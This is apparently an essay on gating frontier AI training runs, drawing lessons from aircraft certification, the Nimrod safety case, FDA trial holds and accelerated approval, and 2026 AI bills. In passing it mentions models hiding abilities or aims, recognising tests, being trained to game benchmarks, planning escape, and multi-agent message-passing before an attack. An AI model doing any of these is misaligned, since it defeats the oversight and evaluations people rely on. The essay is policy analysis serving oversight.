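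Boeing says it told the FAA many times that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff saw this in test flights. This seems partly true. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the increased range but other FAA offices did not. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

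On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar false reading, killing 157 people. The international reviewers believe that if the FAA had been involved in certifying MCAS, it would probably have required changes that made the design safer.

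### The 2020 law and Boeing's powers today

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA approves each manufacturer employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees risk fines. Before it delegates findings on critical design features, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

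The FAA renewed Boeing's delegated powers in May 2022 for three years instead of the standard five, according to a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). In May 2025 it renewed them for another three years after seeing what it called "improvements in most areas", Shepardson reported for Reuters.

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for finished 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, and for 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, alternating weeks with the FAA (FAA, 2025). Over eight months, findings about production quality were comparable in Boeing's weeks and the FAA's, and since 20 July 2026 Boeing has been allowed to issue the certificates for all of these aircraft (FAA, 2026).

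The alternate weeks were a sensible way to test whether to return a power, and an AI permitting body could copy them. But Boeing knew whose week it was, so the body would do better to choose at random who makes each finding and tell the developer only afterwards. The result is also weak evidence about design approval, where MCAS went wrong, because whether a finished aircraft matches an approved design is a much narrower question than whether the design is safe.

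### The argument for delegation

A regulator cannot employ as many specialists as the companies it regulates, or keep its specialists' knowledge as current. Someone who helped build a flight-control computer will find some faults that a visiting inspector would miss. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that most aviation authorities delegate, and concludes that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays involved.

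Aviation's record supports this. In the five years before the review, there was about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide, and US airline accidents had killed one passenger in more than ten years. Manufacturers' employees made many of the certification findings behind that record. Pilot training, air traffic control and thorough accident investigations also contributed, so nobody can say how much of the record is due to certification, let alone to delegation.

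The argument applies at least as strongly to frontier AI, where outside expertise is scarcer. But airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, and investigators can use the rare crash to correct a bad finding. A permitting body for frontier AI would see far fewer training runs, and a single bad finding could lead to a disaster.

### The Nimrod safety case

Boeing's delegates worked in a system based on standards. The loss of a British military aircraft shows that a safety case can also fail, even with an independent adviser.

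On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after mid-air refuelling. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no fire suppression. The aircraft exploded, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review, which reported in 2009. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), he traced the danger to design changes that began in the 1960s.

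The Nimrod had a recent safety case. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturer, drew it up with a Ministry of Defence project team, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years, ending in March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to passages from the Review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The Review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

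BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", according to the Review's summary, which is reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The hazard that destroyed XV230 was among those not properly dealt with. The project team still accepted the safety case, at a PowerPoint presentation. The Review found that QinetiQ had not read BAE Systems' reports properly. Hardly anyone at the Nimrods' home base knew the safety case existed.

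Those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. They also missed a warning when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* says the burst should have been a "wake up call".

This supports Leveson's warning about confirmation bias. But Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to reform them. The Review recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", so that writers would ask how to control the dangers instead of assuming safety. It said each should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. It also said the armed forces should write their own, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

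For AI, a "home-grown" safety case should be one that the engineers who run the training and the staff who answer the alarms help to write but do not approve. A permitting body should also require its reviewers to list what they read and which claims they tested, because an independent adviser who reads and tests nothing makes a bad case look better without improving it.

### Which findings to delegate

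A good rule is to delegate a finding only if two competent people with the same records would almost always reach the same answer. The permitting body should keep anything that is new, could cause severe harm, or depends on judgement.

| Finding | Who should make it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The run has stayed within its permitted compute | Developer's delegate | Anyone can compare the meter with the permit |
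| Only approved staff can reach the weights | Developer's delegate, with surprise inspections | The access records settle most of it |
| A new checkpoint passed a fixed, agreed test | Developer's delegate, with random reruns | The method leaves little to judge |
| How severe a failure could be | Permitting body | This decides how strict every other check must be |
| The model is not hiding abilities or aims | Permitting body and its testers | No agreed standard exists |
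| A change does not affect the safety case | Permitting body | Boeing did not flag MCAS as significant |
| The safety case as a whole is acceptable | Permitting body | Somebody outside has to see all the parts together |

The permitting body can keep delegates honest by redoing the work behind a small random sample of their findings. If 5 percent of a delegate's findings are wrong, a sample of 60 gives about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one error, by the 3/n rule.

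The FAA's late handovers also suggest that once the permitting body has kept a finding for itself, it should not delegate that finding during the same run, least of all because it is short of staff. If it cannot make the finding in time, it should extend the hold.

### Who employs the checker

A delegate employed by the developer knows the system well but depends on the developer for promotion. The international reviewers found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegates. Boeing also expected them to try to resolve problems internally before going to the FAA, and to submit a summary of any conversation with the agency.

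The permitting body could employ the delegates itself and charge the developer for them. This is the safest arrangement, but the delegates would gradually lose touch with the engineering. Alternatively, they could stay on the developer's staff, while the permitting body appoints them, approves their pay and decides whether the developer may dismiss them. Either way, they need to be able to contact the permitting body without telling a manager. The stricter independence rules described earlier should still apply to outside testers, who attack the safety case instead of making routine findings.

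The senior staff who can veto OpenAI's training runs are not delegates in this sense, because no regulator appointed them, and none can overrule them or revoke their veto power.

### Which changes reopen the case

The original 737 dates from 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that modifies an approved design only has to reassess the parts it changes and those the change affects. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately deal with their combined effect. In 2021 the inspector general recommended updating the rule, and in mid-2026 still listed the update as unfinished.

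The manufacturer also had too much say in what counted as a change worth examining. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reports the inspector general's finding that the FAA relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes. An AI developer should instead log every change, and the permitting body should decide which ones matter. To avoid reading thousands of entries, it could agree beforehand on a list of changes that always reopen the relevant part of the case:

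- the model gets a new tool, credential or network connection;
- the developer raises any limit on what the model may do, such as how long it can work without supervision;
- the developer weakens, replaces or switches off a safeguard;
- training begins to reward a new kind of task;
- a test or an incident contradicts an assumption in the case, even if no rule required the test.

The second item would have reopened the hazard assessment after the increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and the last would have required Boeing to report its slow simulator test.

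Small changes need a fixed baseline. Suppose the case reopens only when a score for hacking skill rises by more than 10 percent. If each new checkpoint scores 8 percent higher than the one before, ten checkpoints raise the score by a factor of:

1.08¹⁰ ≈ 2.2

The model's score has more than doubled without any single step triggering a review. The permitting body should therefore compare each checkpoint with the last version it fully reviewed, and review the whole case again after a set number of changes.

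### Spotting a case written to be filed

Haddon-Cave lists a dozen faults common in military safety cases. A reviewer of an AI safety case could look for most of them with a few questions:

- Who wrote it? The reviewer can ask someone on the night shift to find the case and explain which alarm would stop the run.
- What did the developer change because of it? If the answer is nothing, the developer had probably made up its mind before writing it.
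- Which hazards are still open? The number should be on the first page, and the worst hazards should get the most attention.
- Does it describe the system as it runs today? The reviewer can compare it with the settings on the machines, since many military cases described old aircraft as their designers had left them.
- Did earlier auditors test the safeguards, or only confirm that the paperwork existed?
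- Can one person read the main argument in a day? Haddon-Cave suspected that consultants made some cases long to justify their invoices.

The last question puts thorough developers at a disadvantage, since much of the detail in a long document such as Anthropic's August risk report is useful to critics. A developer could make its argument in about 20 pages and link each claim to its evidence, so that reviewers could spend most of their time on the claims that worry them.

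## Permitting on incomplete evidence: the medicines precedent

A reviewer can read a good safety case closely and still lack the evidence to decide. Medicines regulators are often in this position, because nobody can learn what a drug does to people without giving it to some of them, and patients may die while a company gathers more data. Regulators let more people take a drug as the evidence grows, and they sometimes approve it for sale before the evidence is complete. Early approval has a weaker record than gradually widening access. An AI permitting body would be tempted to approve early too, because releasing compute in return for a promise of later tests avoids a conflict with the developer.

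### Why trials need permission

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier AI models, recounts how American drug law developed. From 1938, companies had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only 60 days to refuse. If it did nothing, the company could start selling.

In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence was inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. Meanwhile, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children.

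Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States, but it caused 17 abnormal births there. Companies could hand out unapproved drugs for research, and the American distributor had supplied thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave it to about 20,000 patients. A review required only before sale missed most of the exposure, as it would for an AI model that a developer uses internally. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA more time to review new drugs, required proof that drugs work, and tightened control over human trials.

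### Thirty days, then a hold

A company now has to file an application with the FDA before it first tests a drug on people. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the company may begin testing 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays a trial or suspends one already under way.

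The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds for putting a clinical trial on hold. The FDA can put a first trial on hold if it would expose people to unreasonable risk, if the investigators are unqualified, or if the application has too little information to assess the risk. It can also put a later trial on hold if the design is clearly too poor to answer the trial's question. Staff can give the order by telephone and explain it in writing within 30 days. While the trial is on hold, nobody new may join, and patients already in it normally stop taking the drug. Once the company has answered every objection, the FDA has 30 days to review the answer, but the trial stays on hold until the FDA allows it to proceed.

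If the FDA does not respond, a new trial can therefore begin, but a suspended one remains suspended. When explaining its rules, the FDA acknowledged that they give reviewers "little time to decide". Granting permission automatically after a deadline favours the applicant, especially when the regulator is short of staff.

The risk is tolerable for a first drug trial, which exposes a few dozen consenting volunteers under medical care, but would be much harder to defend for frontier training. A drug trial often lasts months or years, so a hold that comes a month late still prevents a lot of exposure. By then, the 29-day training run described earlier would already be over. A permitting body should therefore require explicit approval for each tranche.

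### More people as the evidence grows

The 3/n rule helps explain why drug trials have phases:

| Phase | Typical number of people | Main purpose | Rate of a serious reaction still possible if nobody has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80 | Find a safe dose | About 4% after 80 people |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | See whether the drug seems to work, and its common side effects | 1% after 300 |
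| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | Compare it with a placebo or another treatment | 0.1% after 3,000 |

Exposure can also grow in steps within a phase. One reason the FDA gives for putting a trial on hold is a plan to dose everyone at once with a product that could cause an unpredictable acute reaction. In London in 2006, staff gave an experimental antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy men in just over an hour. All six suffered organ failure but survived. If staff had waited a day after the first dose, they would probably have harmed only one man.

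AI developers could copy this cheaply by running one agent on a new checkpoint for a day before starting a thousand. This would catch some problems, but not those that arise only when many agents interact, such as the message-passing that preceded the attack on Hugging Face.

### Boards that watch the results

In most large trials, neither patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug, so they cannot tell whether it is harming people. An independent data monitoring board periodically reviews each group's results and advises the company to continue, change or stop the trial. Its members are typically doctors and a statistician with no stake in the outcome. The company usually appoints and pays them, and makes the final decision.

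The board sets its stopping rules beforehand, because repeated looks at the data raise the chance of a false positive. If a drug has no effect, that chance is 5 percent for a single test at the usual 5 percent level, and about 14 percent for five evenly spaced tests at that level. Boards therefore demand much stronger evidence of benefit at early looks, though they may act on weaker evidence of harm.

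The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows that a board can catch harmful drugs. Doctors gave two drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were associated with sudden death. In 1989 the trial's board recommended stopping both. Of 755 patients on the drugs, 63 had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

A more recent warning came in 2026, when the drug company Ipsen withdrew the cancer drug Tazverik from all markets after a monitoring board noticed signs of new blood cancers in a follow-up trial (IntuitionLabs, *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026*, 2026).

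A frontier training run could have a similar board. It would see the results of tests hidden from the training team, so the team could not adjust the model to pass them. But a company in the middle of a billion-dollar run may not take advice to stop, so the board should report to the permitting body, which can withhold the next tranche.

### Approval on a surrogate measure

In 1992, during the AIDS crisis, the FDA introduced accelerated approval for serious diseases. A company can win approval by showing an effect on a surrogate measure, such as a laboratory result or tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA granted only 278 of these approvals up to 2021, according to ICER's *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026).

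The European Union's version, conditional marketing authorisation, must be renewed every year and comes with specific obligations to produce more evidence by set dates. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues, 2026) covers all 26 cancer medicines that received this authorisation in that period. Of the 28 main studies supporting these authorisations, 26 had no comparison group, and the median study measured effectiveness in about 100 patients.

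The heart drugs show how a surrogate can mislead, since they suppressed irregular heartbeats but still killed people. An AI benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, is also a surrogate for what a permitting body wants to know. It has further weaknesses, because developers can train a model to score well on it and the model may recognise the test. Before relying on a benchmark, the body should check whether earlier models' scores predicted the incidents those models later caused.

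Even the confirmatory trials often use surrogates. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examined 38 drugs that the FDA granted accelerated approval between 2012 and 2017. For 23 of them, every confirmatory trial used another surrogate as its main measure.

### How often the follow-up came late

*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent study of cancer drug approvals, covers 167 approved uses from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 102 had won regular approval, 31 had been withdrawn and 34 were still waiting. The withdrawals do not by themselves show that the system failed, because a regulator that accepts uncertain evidence should expect to be wrong sometimes. The problem is that it can take a long time to discover which approvals were mistakes.

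*Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* looked at 177 trials the FDA required for approvals between 2012 and July 2021. Companies had a median of three and a half years to finish them. Of the 100 trials completed or due by September 2021, 54 were late. More recently, *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 American cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation had passed their deadlines.

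Outside cancer, a failed trial rarely ended an approval. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* counted 86 confirmatory trials for approvals between 1992 and 2018. Nine trials, covering eight approved uses, failed to verify that the drug worked. Three of those uses received regular approval based on other trials. Only one lost its approval because of the failure, and that took more than 11 years.

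*Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value*, an older comparison, found the European record no better. By December 2018, companies had met all their clinical obligations for half of the European approvals that had any, but they had done so on time for only one approval. All the obligations still open were behind schedule. In the newer group studied by Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues, 14 of the 26 medicines were still conditional in March 2025. Four of those 14 had passed their last due date, and the other ten had until later in 2025 or beyond.

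*Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* gives a more favorable account. At the end of 2021, only 30 approvals had been waiting for confirmation longer than the median of 3.2 years. Of those, 22 were on schedule, though 12 of the 22 only because their dates had been revised. IntuitionLabs describes the study as an analysis by Amgen, a drug company with an interest in the pathway.

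### Makena

In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. A trial had found that it reduced early births, and the FDA considered this reasonably likely to mean healthier babies. A confirmatory trial with nearly four times as many women found no significant effect on early births or on the babies' health.

In October 2020, the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval of Makena. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) shows that the FDA took ten months to grant the company's request for a hearing. Preparing for the hearing took another 14 months, partly because of disputes over documents. By then the company accepted that the trial had not verified the benefit to babies, and the outside advisers agreed by 15 votes to none. But the company still argued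 that Makena could prevent early births, because the trial had enrolled lower-risk women, mostly outside the United States.

Early approval may have created part of that problem. American women could get the drug from their doctors, so they had less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. In April 2023, 30 months after the proposal, FDA announced that it was withdrawing approval of Makena and its generic versions.

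### Aducanumab

In March 2019, Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after an interim analysis suggested they would fail. Fuller data later favoured a high dose in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020, ten of the FDA's 11 outside advisers rejected the favourable trial as primary evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021 because the drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen had until 2030 to report on a confirmatory trial.

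In January 2024 Biogen dropped the drug and ended the trial before completing it, citing its business priorities, and the approval formally ended that November, according to IntuitionLabs.

The FDA also granted accelerated approval to a similar drug, lecanemab, in January 2023 on the same surrogate, amyloid clearance, but this time the confirmatory trial was already nearly complete. Regular approval therefore followed only six months later. The trial found that lecanemab modestly slowed decline. This suggests that amyloid clearance had some value as a measure, but it could not show by itself whether aducanumab helped anyone.

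### The 2022 reform

Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in December 2022, allowing it to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The FDA can also set enrolment targets and milestones. FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025) explains that the agency can withdraw approval if a company does not pursue the trial with due diligence.

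Companies seem to be starting confirmatory trials earlier. Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?* reports that 10 of the 11 novel drugs with accelerated approval in 2023 had confirmatory trials under way or complete. Premier Research's *Accelerated approval and confirmatory trials* reports that the FDA declined to approve one drug because the confirmatory part of its trial had not begun enrolling patients. The reform probably deserves only part of the credit, because early starts were already becoming more common.

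Starting the confirmatory trial early is also associated with faster withdrawal. Among the withdrawn cancer approvals that Tibau and colleagues studied, the median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years if the confirmatory trial had begun by approval and 7.3 years if it had not. The size of that difference is uncertain because there were only 31 withdrawals and the times varied widely in both groups.

The first drug to go through the new withdrawal procedure was Pepaxto, for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. It took about seven months from proposal to decision, compared with 30 for Makena and 11 for the cancer drug Avastin, according to Tobolowsky and Butler (2024), in *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*. But FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto* (2024) shows that the confirmatory results arrived in May 2021, ten weeks after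 approval and more than two years before the decision. Median survival was about five months shorter on Pepaxto than on the comparison drug, though the overall difference in survival could have been due to chance.

The FDA placed a partial hold on Pepaxto's trials within two months of those results, but did not withdraw the drug's approval until February 2024, almost three years after the results. In the meantime, the company asked to withdraw the drug and then changed its mind. The FDA could restrict the trials at once, whereas ending the approval required notice, an appeal and public comment. A permitting body should therefore keep a power like the clinical hold for as long as training continues, and let the developer argue its case while the chips are idle or used for other work.

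### Releasing compute on a promise

Sometimes a permitting body will still want to let a run continue before every test is complete. Suppose the testers reach a hold point on the million-chip run with everything done except a four-day set of biological tests. The body could release four days of compute:

4 × 10²⁰ operations per second × 345,600 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The testers would already be testing the checkpoint, and the permit would state which result stops the run. If no results arrived, the compute would run out and training would stop without anyone having to withdraw permission. If the body instead released the whole 17-day tranche and asked for the results within a month, the developer could finish the run before it had to report anything.

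The permitting body should allow only some evidence to come late. It should still test containment first, because containment has to work while the other results are pending.

Expiry helps only if the body is willing to refuse a renewal. Routine renewals would turn a series of four-day permits into permission for the whole run. Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues record that one of the 26 European cancer medicines lost its authorisation after a recommendation not to renew it, and that a second was withdrawn at its maker's request.

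### Is a frontier model enough like a drug?

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a system that requires a minimum of experiments and makes a government licence depend at least partly on the results. They argue that a simple version would suit frontier AI poorly. The regulated product is hard to define, and nobody can put reliable probabilities on the worst harms, which can also spread beyond the user. Many companies also help to build and deploy a model. They still see a possible role for approval regulation once regulators have learned from other AI rules and testing methods have improved.

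*Certified Safe* is more optimistic. It argues that approval regulation suits frontier models because there are few of them and they are developed in a fairly standard way, and that checks before training can protect against theft. Under its scheme, a large run would need authorisation before it starts, and the tests for deployment would be agreed while training continues. But it bases this mainly on aircraft certification, and it lists writing a complete set of safety requirements and designing reliable experiments among the main unsolved problems.

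The FDA approves a drug for a particular illness at a particular dose, although doctors may prescribe it for other uses. A general model has no defined use. That is a strong objection to a licence for public release, but a weaker one to a training gate, because the developer has to defend a much narrower claim, such as that another week of training in a named data centre is acceptably safe.

A drug also stays the same from batch to batch, while a model changes with every update, so a model's approval has to expire much sooner.

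The lack of randomised trials is harder to overcome. Testers can randomly assign people to attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with or without a model's help, and measure the difference. They cannot test a frontier model's effect on the whole world this way, because there is no second world without the model to compare. A comparison group also would not reveal a model's plan to escape if such plans were rare.

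Medicine and AI also differ in who bears the risk. A dying patient who takes a poorly tested drug accepts the risk and may gain from it. When an AI developer trains a model with incomplete evidence that it is safe, much of the gain goes to the company, while people who never agreed to the risk could be harmed. That justifies a stricter standard for early permission in AI than in medicine.

### What waiting costs

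Delaying a product also harms the people it would have helped. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much accelerated approval had achieved for patients on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Between 2012 and 2020, about 179,000 of them received cancer drugs for 90 newly approved uses before the evidence was complete. By the end of 2022 they had gained an estimated 76,164 years of life, which they would have lost if the regulator had insisted on confirmatory trials first.

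Three of the 90 approvals produced 68 percent of the years of life gained. Fewer than half of the patients got a drug that lengthened lives, and 17 percent got a drug for a use that later lost its approval. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. The estimate of years gained depends on a model that extrapolates survival from trial results. It counts only gains from drugs with a proven survival benefit, so it may leave out harm from others.

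Nobody has a comparable estimate for frontier AI, but a hold could delay medical research or better defences against hacking. The FDA lets some seriously ill patients take unapproved drugs outside a trial, and a permitting body could similarly let selected researchers use a held checkpoint inside a secure enclave. It would have to guess which uses were worth the risk. Drug regulators have some basis for that guess, because Tibau and colleagues found that the odds of withdrawal were more than four times as high for drugs whose early results showed little benefit. An AI permitting body could start by asking applicants for early results, such as a problem the previous model nearly solved.

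## Deciding, refusing and revoking: legal powers and time limits

The FDA could restrict Pepaxto's trials at once but had to go through a long legal procedure to end the drug's approval. A permitting body for frontier AI could likewise act only as fast as its legal powers allowed. If testers found a flaw in the sandbox, training would stop within days only if a legislature had already settled who may stop it, on what evidence, and what happens during an appeal.

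No law in force appears to let anyone refuse a developer compute because its next training run looks unsafe. But in late November and early December 2026, American legislators published several proposals that come close to granting that power.

### Who decides

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, but all three leave the decision to train with the developer. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It followed the governor's veto of an earlier bill, SB 1047 (Economic Security Project, *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader*, 2025). SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down.

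New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois law, a developer could still start its next training run immediately after a damning audit report.

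The European Commission has stronger powers under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents, have experts test a general-purpose model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need the Commission's permission to train or release a model, so it has to notice a problem before it can act.

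The US federal government relies on Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which is voluntary. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) explains that national security officials build a classified benchmark for hacking skill, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed the threshold. Participating developers then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

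The NSA's director therefore both sets the standard and applies it, and the Federation of American Scientists objects that outsiders cannot catch mistakes. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres take no money from the developers they would assess, but they work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The American arrangement is hard to defend because of its secrecy. Britain's nuclear regulator also writes the principles it applies, but anyone can read them and object.

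*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills that would create a regulator inside the Department of Commerce with power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, long enough to complete the 29-day run described earlier almost 19 times.

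All three bills would put the regulator in a department that also promotes the American AI industry. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would avoid this by creating a separate Department of Artificial Intelligence, but it would also permanently ban superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Congress could create the separate department without adopting the ban.

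| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who can intervene | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | California's in force; the others from January 2027 | State officials | Nothing directly; they can penalise breaches of the disclosure and audit rules |
| EU AI Act | In force | European Commission | Supply of a model in the EU |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | NSA director | Nothing by law; participants delay release by up to 30 days |
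| Lieu–Moran bill | Introduced in July 2026 | Department of Homeland Security | A model's operation, in an emergency |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | New regulator in the Department of Commerce | Dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | New regulator in the Department of Commerce | Release of any covered model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Secretary of Commerce and a federal testing centre | Release; possibly also growth in compute and other inputs |
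| California's SB 27 | Introduced on 7 December 2026 | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | Research use of compute above a set share; early use of new models in AI research |

### Proposals that reach compute

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is the closest of these to conditional release. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes its two main rules, which would start on 1 April 2027. They would apply to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year. The developer could use at most a fixed percentage of its compute for that research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. It would also have to wait a fixed period after last changing a model's weights before using the model to automate frontier research.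 The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the waiting period.

Suppose the cap were 40 percent. A developer with a million chips could use 400,000 of them for research, so even if it used them for nothing else, its 29-day training run would take:

10²⁷ ÷ (0.4 × 4 × 10²⁰) = 6.25 million seconds, or about 72 days

The cap would slow the run by the same amount whether or not the developer had a good safety case. To turn it into conditional release, legislators could start every developer at a low percentage and let the regulator raise it for those whose safety cases withstand independent red-teaming.

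From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could set further limits on the pace of development or require a minimum share of compute for safety work. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* notes that the office would first have to make formal findings and review less burdensome options. The office mainly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, so it would need new technical staff. It would also have little means of checking compliance at first. Lifland and colleagues point out that independent verification of developers' compute reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and that the regulator could not audit them itself before then. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, which makes their criticism more persuasive.

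The April start date is ambitious. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislature's session begins in earnest on 4 January. An ordinary California statute takes effect in the January after it passes, so an April start would require a two-thirds vote in both houses to pass the bill as an urgent measure.

A companion bill, AB 1, is more conventional. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarises it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators, real enforcement and a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that other California bills introduced that day would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans.

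At the federal level, SAFE would let the government's testing centre, CAISI, set bounds on how fast capabilities grow or "on inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute and data are inputs, so CAISI might be able to introduce conditional release by regulation. But the Supreme Court has become reluctant to read sweeping economic powers into a general phrase, so Congress should name compute in the law, along with the power to release it in tranches and to refuse further tranches.

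The companies' own proposals have also moved towards controls on training. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for a power to block or reverse a model's release if outside testing found unacceptable risks in any of four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. In November, Amodei proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. That outline would also let the government block risky training. Microsoft's December 2026 framework includes restricting compute, but as a late step, when the developer may already have dangerous weights.

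### Who has to prove what

Conditional release puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is refused access if the evidence is inconclusive. The burden has to fall on the developer because nobody can prove that a model is dangerous before it exists.

OpenAI seems to have accepted this in November, when Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on capability. The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, proposed by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, would require independent testing before anyone uses or deploys the most capable systems.

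Senators negotiating a bill in September took a middle position. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), they considered imposing a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm, and letting the commerce secretary ask for proof of those steps. A developer would have had to produce evidence, but not necessarily before training.

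Anthropic would limit the regulator much more tightly. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) sets out options for legislators, including one under which an agency could act only on four kinds of violation:

- the developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
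- the developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards.

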